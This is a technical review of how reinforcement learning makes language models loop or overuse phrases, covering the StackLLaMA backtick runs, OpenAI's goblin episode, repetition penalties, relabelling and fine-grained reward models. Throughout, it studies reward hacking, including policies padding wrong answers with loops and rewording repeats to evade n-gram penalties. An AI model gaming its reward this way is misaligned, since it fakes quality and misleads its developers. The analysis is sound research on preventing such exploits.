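*StackLLaMa*, a Hugging Face tutorial by Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023), does describe loops. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model. That reward model learned from 100,000 pairs of answers ranked by users' votes. The reinforcement learning used PPO with a KL penalty and updated only small adapter layers added to the frozen LLaMA weights.

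The team's account of the failure is available second-hand, in a reader's highlights of the project's blog post, *StackLlama*. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped, and the policy's answers consisted mostly of three backticks, repeated. On Stack Exchange and many other sites, a line of three backticks marks the start or end of a code block. The team's explanation was that answers with code blocks usually rank higher than answers without them, so the reward model had learned to score the backticks highly.

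The explanation is plausible and resembles the ellipsis case in Pang and colleagues' translation experiments. In the training data, backticks nearly always surround code, so the reward model could predict votes well by checking for backticks. The votes are not evidence that users like backticks with no code between them. The rising reward also fits a policy that has found a flaw in its reward model, whereas in the process-reward collapse that Cheng and colleagues logged, the reward fell as the loops spread.

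Still, the correlation explains one code block better than it explains a page of backticks. For the reward alone to produce a loop, each additional mark would have to raise the score. Otherwise, the reward may have taught the policy to start with a backtick mark, and the policy may then have kept repeating it because language models tend to continue repeated patterns. Scoring the same answer with no code block, one empty block and twenty empty blocks would distinguish these explanations. The highlights don't include these scores, sample answers or KL values.

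The team expected the KL penalty to counteract such exploits in general, but once a run of backticks has begun, each further backtick may add little to the penalty.

Average answer length would probably not have revealed the problem. The training loop in Hugging Face's tutorial sets the length of each answer with a separate sampler, so the policy had limited control over how long its answers were. To find the repetition, a developer would have had to read the answers, as this team did, or count repeated n-grams.

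### Loops and gibberish from other causes

Users of open training libraries also post about runs that went wrong, often with a few lines of output and a request for help. These posts are weak evidence about reward models because many ordinary faults also produce repetitive text.

In *TRL loss blowing up*, RajSang describes training the summarisation model Pegasus on news articles with Hugging Face's TRL library. The loss exploded and the model wrote gibberish. The reward was based on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so no reward model was involved. RajSang reported gibberish in general, not loops, and did not know the cause. The exploding loss suggests that the updates became unstable, which can ruin a policy under any reward.

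Another user saw sensible samples throughout a PPO run, then got gibberish from the saved model on the same prompts. If the policy had learned to write gibberish from the reward, the samples during training should have contained it too. A mismatch between the training and inference set-ups is more likely, such as different padding, different sampling settings or adapter weights that failed to load.

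A third user's model, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), produced strings like "a a a a a a", and the problem grew worse with more training steps. DPO adjusts a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It uses no separate reward model, and in its usual form the model does not sample answers during training. Repetition that increases with training is therefore not enough to show that a learned reward model caused it.

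Missing end tokens are another commonly suspected cause of loops. Many set-ups pad short texts with the end token and exclude padding from the loss. If the code also excludes the real end token, the model never learns to stop. It then writes until it reaches the length limit, often repeating itself. This fault usually arises during supervised fine-tuning, so the same loops should appear in the model's answers before reinforcement learning begins.

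A convincing report of a reward-driven loop would need samples from before and during training, drawn with the same settings, and reward model scores for looping and non-looping answers to the same prompts. If the looping answers do not score higher, the reward is at most an indirect cause.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most detailed account from a developer, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), concerns a single word, "goblin". It describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common.

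The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy. Its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

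This difference alone could have come from the instructions, or from users who choose a nerdy personality and then ask about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore took answers from reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

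Comparing answers to the same task rules out easier tasks as the only reason that answers mentioning creatures scored well, but it does not establish whether the reward favoured the word itself. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Scoring the same answer with "goblin" and with a plain word in its place would settle this. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference, which affects how fast a word can spread.

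The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions during training. One possible explanation, based on the toy model of looping, is that an update raises the log-odds of a goblin by the same amount in both settings. If the share of answers with a goblin then rises from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy instructions, a share of 0.01% elsewhere rises to about 0.03%. We would expect equal proportional growth if both settings share most of the parameters that produce the word. The absolute numbers could still be very different, and OpenAI does not give them.

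### From one model to the next

OpenAI also describes how a phrase can persist after the reward that favoured it is removed. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the high-scoring answers contain the word "goblin", the next model learns it by imitation before its own reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

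Reusing answers this way could make a stock phrase spread considerably faster. Fine-tuning on answers that already contain the phrase can skip much of the slow early stage seen in the toy model. It can also weaken the KL penalty, because mentioning goblins adds little to the penalty if the reference model already mentions them often.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the explanation that the word spread through the fine-tuning data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have influenced it directly, and the account does not separate the two effects.

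OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. That drop is not evidence that the model had changed, because the personality had produced two thirds of the mentions, and withdrawing its instructions would reduce the total even with identical parameters. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction for GPT-5.5 to avoid the creatures, which also suppresses the word without removing the learned tendency. To change the training itself, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the data.

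The account does not specify what kind of reward the Nerdy signal was. It could have been a reward model trained on human judgments or a language-model judge given a description of the personality. The case shows that a reward for style can favour an unintended word, but it is not clear evidence about human raters, because a judge instructed to look for playful language could have favoured goblins even if no person did.

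### Frequency and cause

These reports cannot show how often rewards cause repetition. The StackLLaMA team wrote that it saw the backtick problem "fairly rarely" and that its final model came after many experiments and failed runs, but the highlights give no count of either. Developers seldom publish the runs they abandon, and the failures that become public tend to be easy to notice and are often funny. OpenAI included goblins in its first check only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be included. A dull phrase such as "in accordance with", which took over one of the translation models trained by Pang and colleagues, could spread as far without anyone complaining.

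The cause is hard to identify even when a report is detailed. Lambert says it is an open question which training errors lead to the failures seen in over-optimised chat models. He lists a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences, one that overfits its training data, and errors in training the policy. The backtick case does not clearly fit any of these, because the reward model may have predicted votes on real answers very well and failed only on text that no Stack Exchange user would write.

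Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second only to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Checking against a second reward model could expose a phrase that the first happened to overrate, as may have happened with "thoghtwise". It would be less useful for the backticks, because code blocks are correlated with high votes in both halves of the data, and both reward models would probably learn that correlation.

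The most direct evidence would come from an ablation, in which a team repeats the run from the same starting model with only the suspected reward removed. None of these reports includes one. OpenAI's fixes included both removing the Nerdy reward and filtering the training data, so if goblins disappear from later models, either change could be responsible.

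## Repetition penalties added to the reward

OpenAI could drop the Nerdy reward because it served a single optional personality. A reward that teaches the main task has to stay, but developers can subtract an amount from it for repeated text. If $R(y)$ is the original reward of answer $y$ and $c(y)$ measures the answer's repetition, the policy trains on

$$R'(y) = R(y) - w\,c(y)$$

The weight $w$ is the number of points subtracted from the reward for each unit of repetition. Such penalties have had mixed results in trials. One improved a reasoning model's accuracy and shortened its answers, while another reduced the number of competition problems a smaller model answered correctly by a third.

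### When the penalty outweighs the loop

In the toy model of looping, answers that loop score $D$ points more on average than the others. The penalty changes this gap to

$$D' = D - w\,(c_{\text{loop}} - c_{\text{other}})$$

where $c_{\text{loop}}$ and $c_{\text{other}}$ are the average measured repetition of looping and other answers. Training discourages loops only if $D'$ is negative, so $w$ has to exceed $D/(c_{\text{loop}} - c_{\text{other}})$. Suppose looping answers score 0.3 points more, and the average repetition is 0.7 in looping answers and 0.1 in the rest. The break-even weight is then 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

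Near this point, small changes in the weight of the repetition penalty have large effects. With a KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of looping by $\exp(D'/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor in this example is 403 with no repetition penalty, 3.3 at a weight of 0.4, and 0.3 at a weight of 0.6.

A penalty can pass this test on average while some loops still raise the total reward. Suppose $c(y)$ is the share of an answer's tokens that are repeats, the weight is 1, and the original reward adds 0.01 points for every extra copy of a ten-token sentence. The answer has 400 tokens of normal text and then loops.

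| Tokens in the loop | Added reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

A penalty based on the share of repeated text levels off because the share can never exceed 1, while the reward keeps growing. It would not train a policy that already writes long loops to stop. A fixed penalty for each repeated token avoids this problem.

### Charging each repeated token

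*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* uses a charge of this kind. Its algorithm needs a run length $N$ and a negative amount $P$, and goes through the answer once:

1. Set the penalty of every token to 0 and start an empty record of runs.
2. At each position, read the run of $N$ tokens that begins there.
3. If the run is already in the record, set the penalty of all $N$ tokens to $P$.
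4. Add the run to the record and move to the next position.

The third step sets a token's penalty instead of adding to it, so a token inside several repeated runs is penalized only once. The first occurrence of a run is not penalized.

In the 14-word sentence "the plan is good and the plan is good and the plan is good", with each word as a token and $N = 3$, the three-word runs that begin at words 1 to 5 are new. The run at word 6 repeats "the plan is", and every later run is also a repeat, so words 6 to 14 each get the penalty. With $P = -0.05$, the total is −0.45.

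The paper's experiments used $P = -0.05$ but $N = 40$, so this sentence would receive no penalty. A ten-token sentence has to appear five times in a row before any run of 40 tokens recurs. Tokens 11 to 50 are then all penalized, and the total penalty goes from 0 to −2. A correct answer earned between 1 and 2 points, so five copies were enough to cancel it.

### Why the penalty goes on tokens

The team found that penalizing the repeated tokens themselves worked better than the simpler option of deducting one amount from the whole answer. It suggests that feedback about where the repetition occurred is easier to learn from.

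PPO credits a token with the rewards that follow it. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count less, and the team gave each type of reward its own factor:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{m,t+l}$ is the reward of type $m$ (correctness or repetition) that arrives $l$ tokens after token $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$. A low factor for repetition concentrates the penalty near the loop and spares the reasoning before it.

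The second and third columns below show values calculated from the formula for an answer that ends in 1,000 repeated tokens, before subtracting the value model's prediction. The remaining columns show the paper's accuracies on four benchmarks, in percent, with no discount on the correctness reward.

| Repetition discount | Charge at the first repeated token | Charge 500 tokens earlier | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
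|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 19.2 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

The accuracies only partly support a sharply localised penalty. A mild discount of 0.999 did best on three of the four benchmarks, but the stronger discount of 0.99 did worse than no discount on three of the four. The differences are small, and the table doesn't include repetition rates, so it doesn't show which setting suppressed loops best. The paper's other experiments mostly used 0.99.

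The correctness reward has to remain undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 on both rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% measured before reinforcement learning. The policy began to abandon approaches quickly, probably because steps long before the final answer received little credit.

### A reward that paid for length

The team introduced the penalty because its own reward encouraged repetition. A program checked the final answer, with no learned reward model involved, and the number of points then depended on length. A correct answer earned 2 points if it was very short and 1 if it was close to the length limit. A wrong answer of $L$ tokens got

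$$R_{\text{wrong}}(L) = -5\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

which rises from −10 for an empty answer to almost 0 just below the limit $L_{\max}$. An answer that reached the limit got −10. (The printed formula swaps the two end values, and these figures follow the paper's description.) The purpose was to make the policy think longer about problems it could not yet solve.

With enough training, the policy lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the team took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

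The researchers tested the penalty by training the model once with it and once without. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned on long solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview. With the penalty, it did better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter answers. The comparison is fairly clean because both runs started from the same model and used the same reward for correctness and length. However, each condition was run only once, and the paper does not report repetition rates for either. Shorter answers are consistent with less looping, but they could also result from less restatement of any kind.

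The penalty had to be stronger when the policy was often wrong, because the reward gives wrong answers more points for being longer. Lengthening an answer from very short to just under the limit adds about 10 points if it is wrong and subtracts 1 if it is right. If length does not affect correctness, the average gain is 4.5 points at 50% accuracy and 8.9 points at 10%.

The discount that protects good reasoning also limits the penalty for a long loop, even though 0.05 per token looks large enough for either case. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, an extra token in a wrong answer adds at most 0.0011 points to the reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, the penalties counted at any one token add up to at most 0.05/0.01, or 5 points, however long the loop is. Extending a wrong answer from 5,000 to 14,000 tokens adds 7.3 points to the undiscounted length reward, so the first token of such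 a loop could still receive a net positive reward. Further into the loop, the remaining gain drops below 5 points and the penalty outweighs it. Without the discount, the penalty for the same 9,000 tokens would be 450 points.

In another run, the team kept the penalty for exact repeats of 40 tokens but gave longer correct answers up to 10 points and wrong answers none. The penalty did not stop answer length from growing explosively, and the policy became worse at finishing within the limit. The paper does not report how repetitive the extra text was.

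### Subtracting the share of repeated tokens

One experiment in *HAPO* subtracts the share of an answer's tokens that lie inside repeated three-token runs. The total reward is

$$R'(y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + w_{\text{len}}\,\ell(y) - w_{\text{rep}}\,c(y)$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\ell(y)$ is a reward for brevity, and both weights are 1. All three terms are rules.

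The 14-word sentence scores 1.0 or 0.64, depending on whether the first occurrence of a run counts, and the paper is unclear about this. Its description counts all tokens that appear in repeated runs, which suggests that the first occurrence counts. But the paper also says that its penalty follows the token penalty described above, which exempts first occurrences.

Counting the first occurrence of a repeated phrase affects the penalty more for normal text than for loops. If a 1,000-token answer contains 50 three-token phrases that each occur twice, the share of tokens counted as repeated is 0.30 with first occurrences and 0.15 without them, so counting them doubles the penalty. If the answer instead contains one ten-token sentence 50 times, the shares are 0.50 and 0.49, and the penalty hardly changes.

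The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model that often looped in *Wait, Wait, Wait...*. The table gives accuracy in percent and average length in tokens.

| Benchmark | Before training | HAPO | HAPO with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 83.7%, 2,066 | 79.1%, 661 | 73.6%, 404 |
| MATH500 (intermediate) | 79.2%, 6,449 | 81.1%, 2,978 | 73.1%, 2,782 |
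| AIME2024 (competition) | 29.4%, 14,615 | 26.6%, 8,171 | 17.7%, 6,996 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points. On the competition problems, the policy lost a third of its correct answers. On MATH500, accuracy fell by eight points while answers became only 7% shorter. The paper suggests that the penalty may have been too strong and proposes longer runs or a lower weight, but tests neither. It also reports no repetition rates, so it is unknown whether the penalty reduced looping.

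Part of the damage may come from how the penalty combines with the other rewards. The brevity reward is

$$\ell(y) = \cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{h},\, \pi\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $h$ is the length of the shortest correct answer found so far for the same problem. For correct answers, $\ell(y)$ cannot go below −0.7, and for wrong answers it cannot go above 0. A correct answer therefore scores at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0, so without the penalty a correct answer always ranks higher.

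A repetition penalty of up to 1 point removes this guarantee. A correct answer 1.5 times as long as the shortest known one, with 60% of its tokens in repeated runs, would score 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. A short wrong answer with 20% of its tokens in repeated runs would score −0.2, so training would reinforce the wrong answer.

The training settings make such reversals more harmful. *HAPO* uses GRPO with only two answers per problem. If GRPO normalises the scores within each pair, as it usually does, the higher-scoring answer gets the same advantage whether it leads by 0.1 points or a full point. A lower weight would then help only in pairs where it changes which answer ranks first.

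The paper's tests of the brevity weight show how unpredictable the effect of changing a weight can be. Average accuracy was 62.2% at a weight of 1, 59.6% at 0.5, 59.0% at 0.1 and 66.0% at 0. Accuracy fell as the weight dropped from 1 to 0.1, but was highest with the term removed. The paper again offers normalisation as a possible explanation. Halving the repetition weight might therefore not halve the loss of accuracy.

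### Charging for the size of the loop

In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, using a program to check the answers. They subtracted a repetition penalty from the correctness reward before normalisation. The penalty was the share of the answer's tokens inside a detected loop.

The paper describes the penalty as heavier for repetition that starts earlier, which holds for loops that never end. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the penalty is 0.9 points for a loop that starts at token 1,638 and runs to the limit, and 0.1 for one that starts at token 14,746. But the penalty is only 0.05 for an early loop of 500 tokens in an answer that recovers and finishes at 10,000 tokens. The paper does not define the rule for detecting a loop, so it is unclear whether near-copies count.

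This design mostly avoids the reversal that *HAPO*'s penalty allows. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a penalty between 0 and 1 cannot push a correct answer below a wrong one. But correct answers that loop can keep their full advantage. Suppose four answers in a group of 16 are correct and spend 40% of their tokens in a loop, while the other 12 are wrong and do not loop. The correct answers score 0.6 and the rest 0. After normalisation, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would have without the penalty.

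The penalty affects this group only if some correct answer does not loop. If one of the four correct answers does not loop, its advantage is 2.62 and the other three each have an advantage of 1.35. Training then favours the answer without loops, but it still reinforces the loops in the others.

Li, Xiao and colleagues also discard every group in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. *Wait, Wait, Wait...* found the most looping on the hardest problems, where many groups may contain no correct answer and so never receive the penalty.

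The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty and plotted its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions during training. Accuracy fluctuated less with the penalty. The training objective had no KL term to limit how far the policy moved, so a penalty that prevented sudden looping could plausibly have this effect.

However, the curve is weak evidence about repetition. Each competition has 30 problems, so one or two more correct answers can change the score by over five percentage points. Even when the team repeated an evaluation 64 times, the spread of scores could exceed eight points. The team also attributes its models' short answers partly to the penalty, but training included a better answer checker and length limits that increased in stages. The comparison of answer lengths does not separate the effects of these three changes.

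### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested a repetition term on chatbot answers. They wanted to know whether a reward built from simple formulas could replace a learned reward model. Their first formula paid 1 point per 100 words, and the policy repeated itself. They then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word runs that are distinct:

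$$R(y) = \frac{\text{words}}{100} \times \frac{\text{distinct three-word runs}}{\text{all three-word runs}}$$

An answer has almost as many three-word runs as words, so the two counts nearly cancel and the reward is close to the number of distinct runs divided by 100. A verbatim repeat adds no distinct runs, so it barely changes the reward. For the 14-word sentence, the reward is 0.058. Adding "and the plan is good" once more lowers it to 0.056, while the length reward alone would rise from 0.14 to 0.19. The multiplication therefore removes nearly all the gain from looping but barely penalizes it.

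The policy was LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on Anthropic's conversation data and then trained with PPO and a KL penalty for up to 5,000 steps. Repetition was measured in four-token runs. The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average tokens | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.9% | 126 | 0.05 |
| Length | 16.9% | 351 | 0.32 |
| Length × distinct runs | 20.3% | 285 | 0.17 |
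| Length × distinct runs × relevance | 23.2% | 305 | 0.13 |
| Different rewards for open and closed questions | 23.4% | 243 | 0.09 |

The repetition term cut repetition almost in half and raised the win rate. Some of the drop in repetition came from shorter answers, since longer texts contain more repeats. On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, the term raised the win rate from 24.1% to 41.6%. These results also provide the repetition figures missing from the length experiments of Singhal and colleagues. Training on length alone produced much more repetition here despite the KL penalty, although it ran for more steps and its reward had no target length.

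Repetition was still more than three times that of the starting model. The relevance term compares the answer with the question using a pretrained text encoder. In the last version, Kim and Seo stopped rewarding length on questions that need a short factual answer. The reward for those questions depended on similarity to a reference answer, still multiplied by the share of distinct runs. Rewarding length only where it is useful reduced repetition from 0.13 to 0.09 without a stronger repetition term.

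Scores from a learned reward model, used as an independent check on the training, rose for the first 1,000 steps of training on length alone and then fell steadily. With the repetition term, they also fell eventually, but by much less. The term removed most of the gain from verbatim repeats, which delayed the decline but did not make length a good measure of quality. On AlpacaFarm, the policy trained with the repetition term also lost much of its ability on ordinary language tasks, scoring 13.1 on a set of them, compared with 7.4 for length alone and 34.9 for the starting model.

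### Useful repetition and disguised loops

An n-gram penalty compares wording, so it also charges for repetition that an answer needs. Code reuses variable names and function calls, a table repeats its units, and a proof by cases repeats its structure. Consider this argument that a square number leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4:

- If n leaves remainder 0, then n squared leaves remainder 0.
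- If n leaves remainder 1, then n squared leaves remainder 1.
- If n leaves remainder 2, then n squared leaves remainder 0.
- If n leaves remainder 3, then n squared leaves remainder 1.

Without punctuation, it has 44 words. The token rule with $N = 3$ penalizes 33 of them, a share of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the 14-word loop. A penalty on three-word runs would therefore discourage a complete and correct argument more than a useless loop. This may have contributed to the lost accuracy in the *HAPO* trial, where every problem was mathematical.

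Penalizing only longer runs avoids this. The longest repeated stretch in the argument is ten words, so a penalty on runs of 40 doesn't affect it. But such a penalty is easy to evade. If a policy writes "on attempt 12 let me check the sum once more", then the same sentence with 13, 14 and so on, the longest repeated stretch is nine words, so a loop of any length goes unpenalized at $N = 40$.

No run length marks the "attempt" text without also marking the valid argument. Runs of up to nine words mark both, runs of ten mark only the argument, and longer runs mark neither. At $N = 3$, four copies of the "attempt" sentence have a share of 0.63, still below the argument's 0.75. Both texts fill a fixed pattern with new numbers, but each line of the argument also settles another case, which a count of repeated wording cannot detect.

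A policy can avoid the penalty entirely by rewording its repeated phrases. In the collapse that Cheng and colleagues logged, the policy switched to near-synonyms after the team removed the reward for verbatim loops. A penalty makes this switch more likely whenever the original reward still favors the extra content, because rewording then earns the same gain without the penalty. Developers who measure repetition with the penalty's own n-gram formula would see the rate fall and miss the switch to near-synonyms.

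Stock phrases such as "pls halp" also go unpenalized, because the penalty compares text only within one answer. A different penalty could compare several answers. Kim and Seo sampled ten answers to the same question and measured their similarity with Self-BLEU, which counts the n-grams each answer shares with the others. They wanted high similarity for factual questions and low similarity for open ones. A penalty on shared wording would therefore have to distinguish the two kinds of question, or it would push the policy to vary correct facts. Comparing answers from unrelated questions would avoid most of this problem, though greetings and standard warnings would still count as repeats.

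### Using a penalty with a learned reward model

None of these trials added a repetition penalty to a reward model trained on human judgments. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, *HAPO* and *MiroMind-M1* all used their penalties alongside a program that checked answers, and Kim and Seo built their reward from formulas and a text encoder. The penalties' effects on accuracy may not carry over to RLHF on open-ended conversation.

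Kim and Seo also trained other policies on four learned reward models without a repetition term. Repetition rose from 0.05 to between 0.08 and 0.11, while average length grew from 126 tokens to between 154 and 220. Two of these reward models had learned mainly from human judgments, and both produced repetition of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the length reward with its repetition term. The learned reward models evidently encouraged less repetition than a reward for length, and some of the rise would come from longer answers alone. A penalty would have had less to correct in these runs, although an average of 0.10 could hide a few severe loops.

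The break-even condition applies to any reward, but the weight needed to meet it depends on the reward model's scale. A weight of 1 is a much smaller deduction relative to some models' scores than to others'. A developer can estimate $D$ by scoring looping and non-looping answers to the same prompts, then set the weight above the break-even value. The developer needs to repeat the estimate during training because the policy's loops change.

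The translation experiment by Pang and colleagues gives a rough example. Highly repetitive translations scored 0.4 points more on average than less repetitive ones, and their repetition rates differed by at least 0.2. The break-even weight is therefore at most 0.4/0.2, or 2 points. At that weight, a translation with the human average rate of 0.12 would lose only 0.24 points. The true gap may be smaller, though. If the repetition was a side effect of other updates, a weight just above break-even might also be too weak to reverse it.

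An n-gram penalty works best against exact repetition. It would penalize nearly all of a page of backticks like those in the StackLLaMA runs, regardless of the reward model's score. It adds less when the reward model already gives verbatim repeats lower scores, and it misses most of the reworded repeats that reward models also tend to miss.

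## Changing the reward model or its training data

An n-gram penalty leaves the reward model's scores unchanged, so a policy can still gain from any repetition the penalty misses. Developers can instead change what the reward model learns, by collecting new labels on the policy's answers or by training a separate scorer for repetition. They can also bypass the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of looping and normal answers. This direct method has the clearest results, with loop rates from before and after training, but a program rather than people labeled the pairs.

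### New labels on the policy's own answers

A reward model can be inaccurate on text from a model whose answers were not in its training data. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a reward model on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models, then tested it on pairs of answers from the model they wanted to improve. It agreed with human assessors on 56% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Another of their reward models, also trained on other models' answers, did worse than guessing in seven of ten types of task when people preferred the shorter answer. Removing a loop makes an answer shorter, so a reward model like this could easily score the looping version higher.

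The usual remedy is to label answers from the current policy and retrain the reward model. OpenAI did this in its 2020 summarisation project, where an over-optimised policy had ended many summaries with "pls halp". OpenAI trained the third version of the reward model on 47,145 comparisons and the fourth on 64,709. Of the 17,564 new comparisons, 12,081 included at least one summary from one of three policies trained against the third version.

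| Policy's KL divergence from its starting model | Both summaries from this policy | Other summary from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 372 | 2,128 |
| 9.4 | 4,256 | 648 |
| 19.0 | 4,037 | 640 |

These totals overstate how much the fourth reward model could learn about stock phrases. A phrase that appears in both summaries of a pair has little effect on the loss. All eight published samples from the over-optimised policy contain "negatively effecting", so the reward model would rarely learn anything about that phrase from pairs of this policy's summaries. Only five of the eight end with "pls halp", so in about half of random pairs, only one summary would end that way. For the two most heavily trained policies, only 1,288 comparisons paired one of the policy's summaries with one from another source, such as a human-written summary.

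Pairs from a single policy were also the hardest to judge. The least proficient labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers on about 65% of these pairs, compared with an average of 73% across the training data.

OpenAI rated the final policies for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and counted how much they copied from the posts, but it did not measure whether the new labels reduced the repetition of phrases across summaries. Three published summaries from the final small policy contain none of the earlier stock phrases. All three end with a question, which is reasonable because all three posts ask for advice. Three summaries are too few to show whether the stock phrases disappeared, but if they did, it was not because the policy had stayed closer to its starting model. Its KL divergence was 18.0, almost as high as the 19.0 in the table.

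Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied relabelling under more controlled conditions. They ran four rounds, each with new preference labels, a new reward model and a new policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels in place of human raters. The reward models trained on those labels had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Over-optimisation appears in this set-up when the small reward model's score keeps rising while the large one's falls.

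In the first round, the large model's score became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between the two scores narrowed with each round. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds, rather than only the latest ones, made the method more reliable. So did restarting the policy from the supervised model instead of continuing from the previous round. OpenAI had done both. A policy that continued from the previous round did not recover after it over-optimised in the second round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of randomness.

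The toy model of looping suggests a similar difficulty. If 99.9% of a policy's answers loop, reducing the share to 99% takes as many updates as raising it from 0.1% to 1% did, because the policy rarely samples an answer without a loop. Restarting from the supervised model removes the learned loops at once.

The team also combined the reward models from different rounds by taking the average or the lowest of their scores. With the lowest score, a loop would keep earning a high reward only if every version rated it highly. At 70 million parameters, averaging gave no significant gain over using the latest reward model. At 160 million, both methods came close to the results of training on all the labels.

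The experiment did not measure repetition, so it supports relabelling as a remedy for over-optimisation in general, but only indirectly as a remedy for loops. If the 7-billion-parameter model overrated repetition, its labels would carry the same error in every round. The KL coefficient was also 0.0001, a hundredth of the lowest value Lambert gives as common, which let the policies drift much further than usual.

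Relabelling also depends on loops being common enough to appear in the sample. Each round used 1,000 instructions with two answers each. If 0.1% of answers loop, a round contains only about two examples, which gives the new reward model almost no data on loops.

### A separate scorer for repetition

When annotators compare two whole answers, their choice does not record which fault decided it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the faulty parts of an answer and name each fault. They told annotators to label a part repetitive if it repeated information from earlier in the answer, and to supply the earlier text. This definition includes reworded repeats, which an n-gram penalty does not catch.

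The task was to answer factual questions from supplied passages. The researchers grouped irrelevance, repetition and incoherence into one category because annotators can recognise them without checking the passages. Factual errors formed a second category and missing information a third. Each category had its own reward model, and the training reward was a weighted sum of the three models' outputs.

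The scorer for the merged category rates each sub-sentence, meaning the text between two commas, semicolons or sentence ends. Annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of a fault, but for 83% of sub-sentences, two annotators agreed on whether there was one. A sub-sentence gets +1 if the scorer predicts no fault and −1 if it predicts one, multiplied by a weight of 0.3. The factual scorer works the same way on whole sentences, with a weight of 0.5. This gives the policy more local feedback than one score per answer. Each scorer also learns from labels for the individual pieces, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their segment-level reward model without such labels.

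Adding the scores can still reward repetition. If the policy repeats a true sentence that has no commas and both scorers judge it correctly, the repeat loses 0.3 points for repetition and gains 0.5 for being true, a net gain of 0.2. If the sentence has one comma, it loses 0.3 twice, for a net loss of 0.1. At these weights, even a perfect repetition scorer would not prevent loops of short, true sentences. The policy apparently did not exploit this much, since its average answer length grew only from 97 to 102 during reinforcement learning.

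The policy was T5-large, fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of text that the scorers rated free of each fault, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | No irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | No factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% |
| RLHF with one preference score | 48.2% | 78.1% |
| RLHF with separate scorers | 51.3% | 81.6% |

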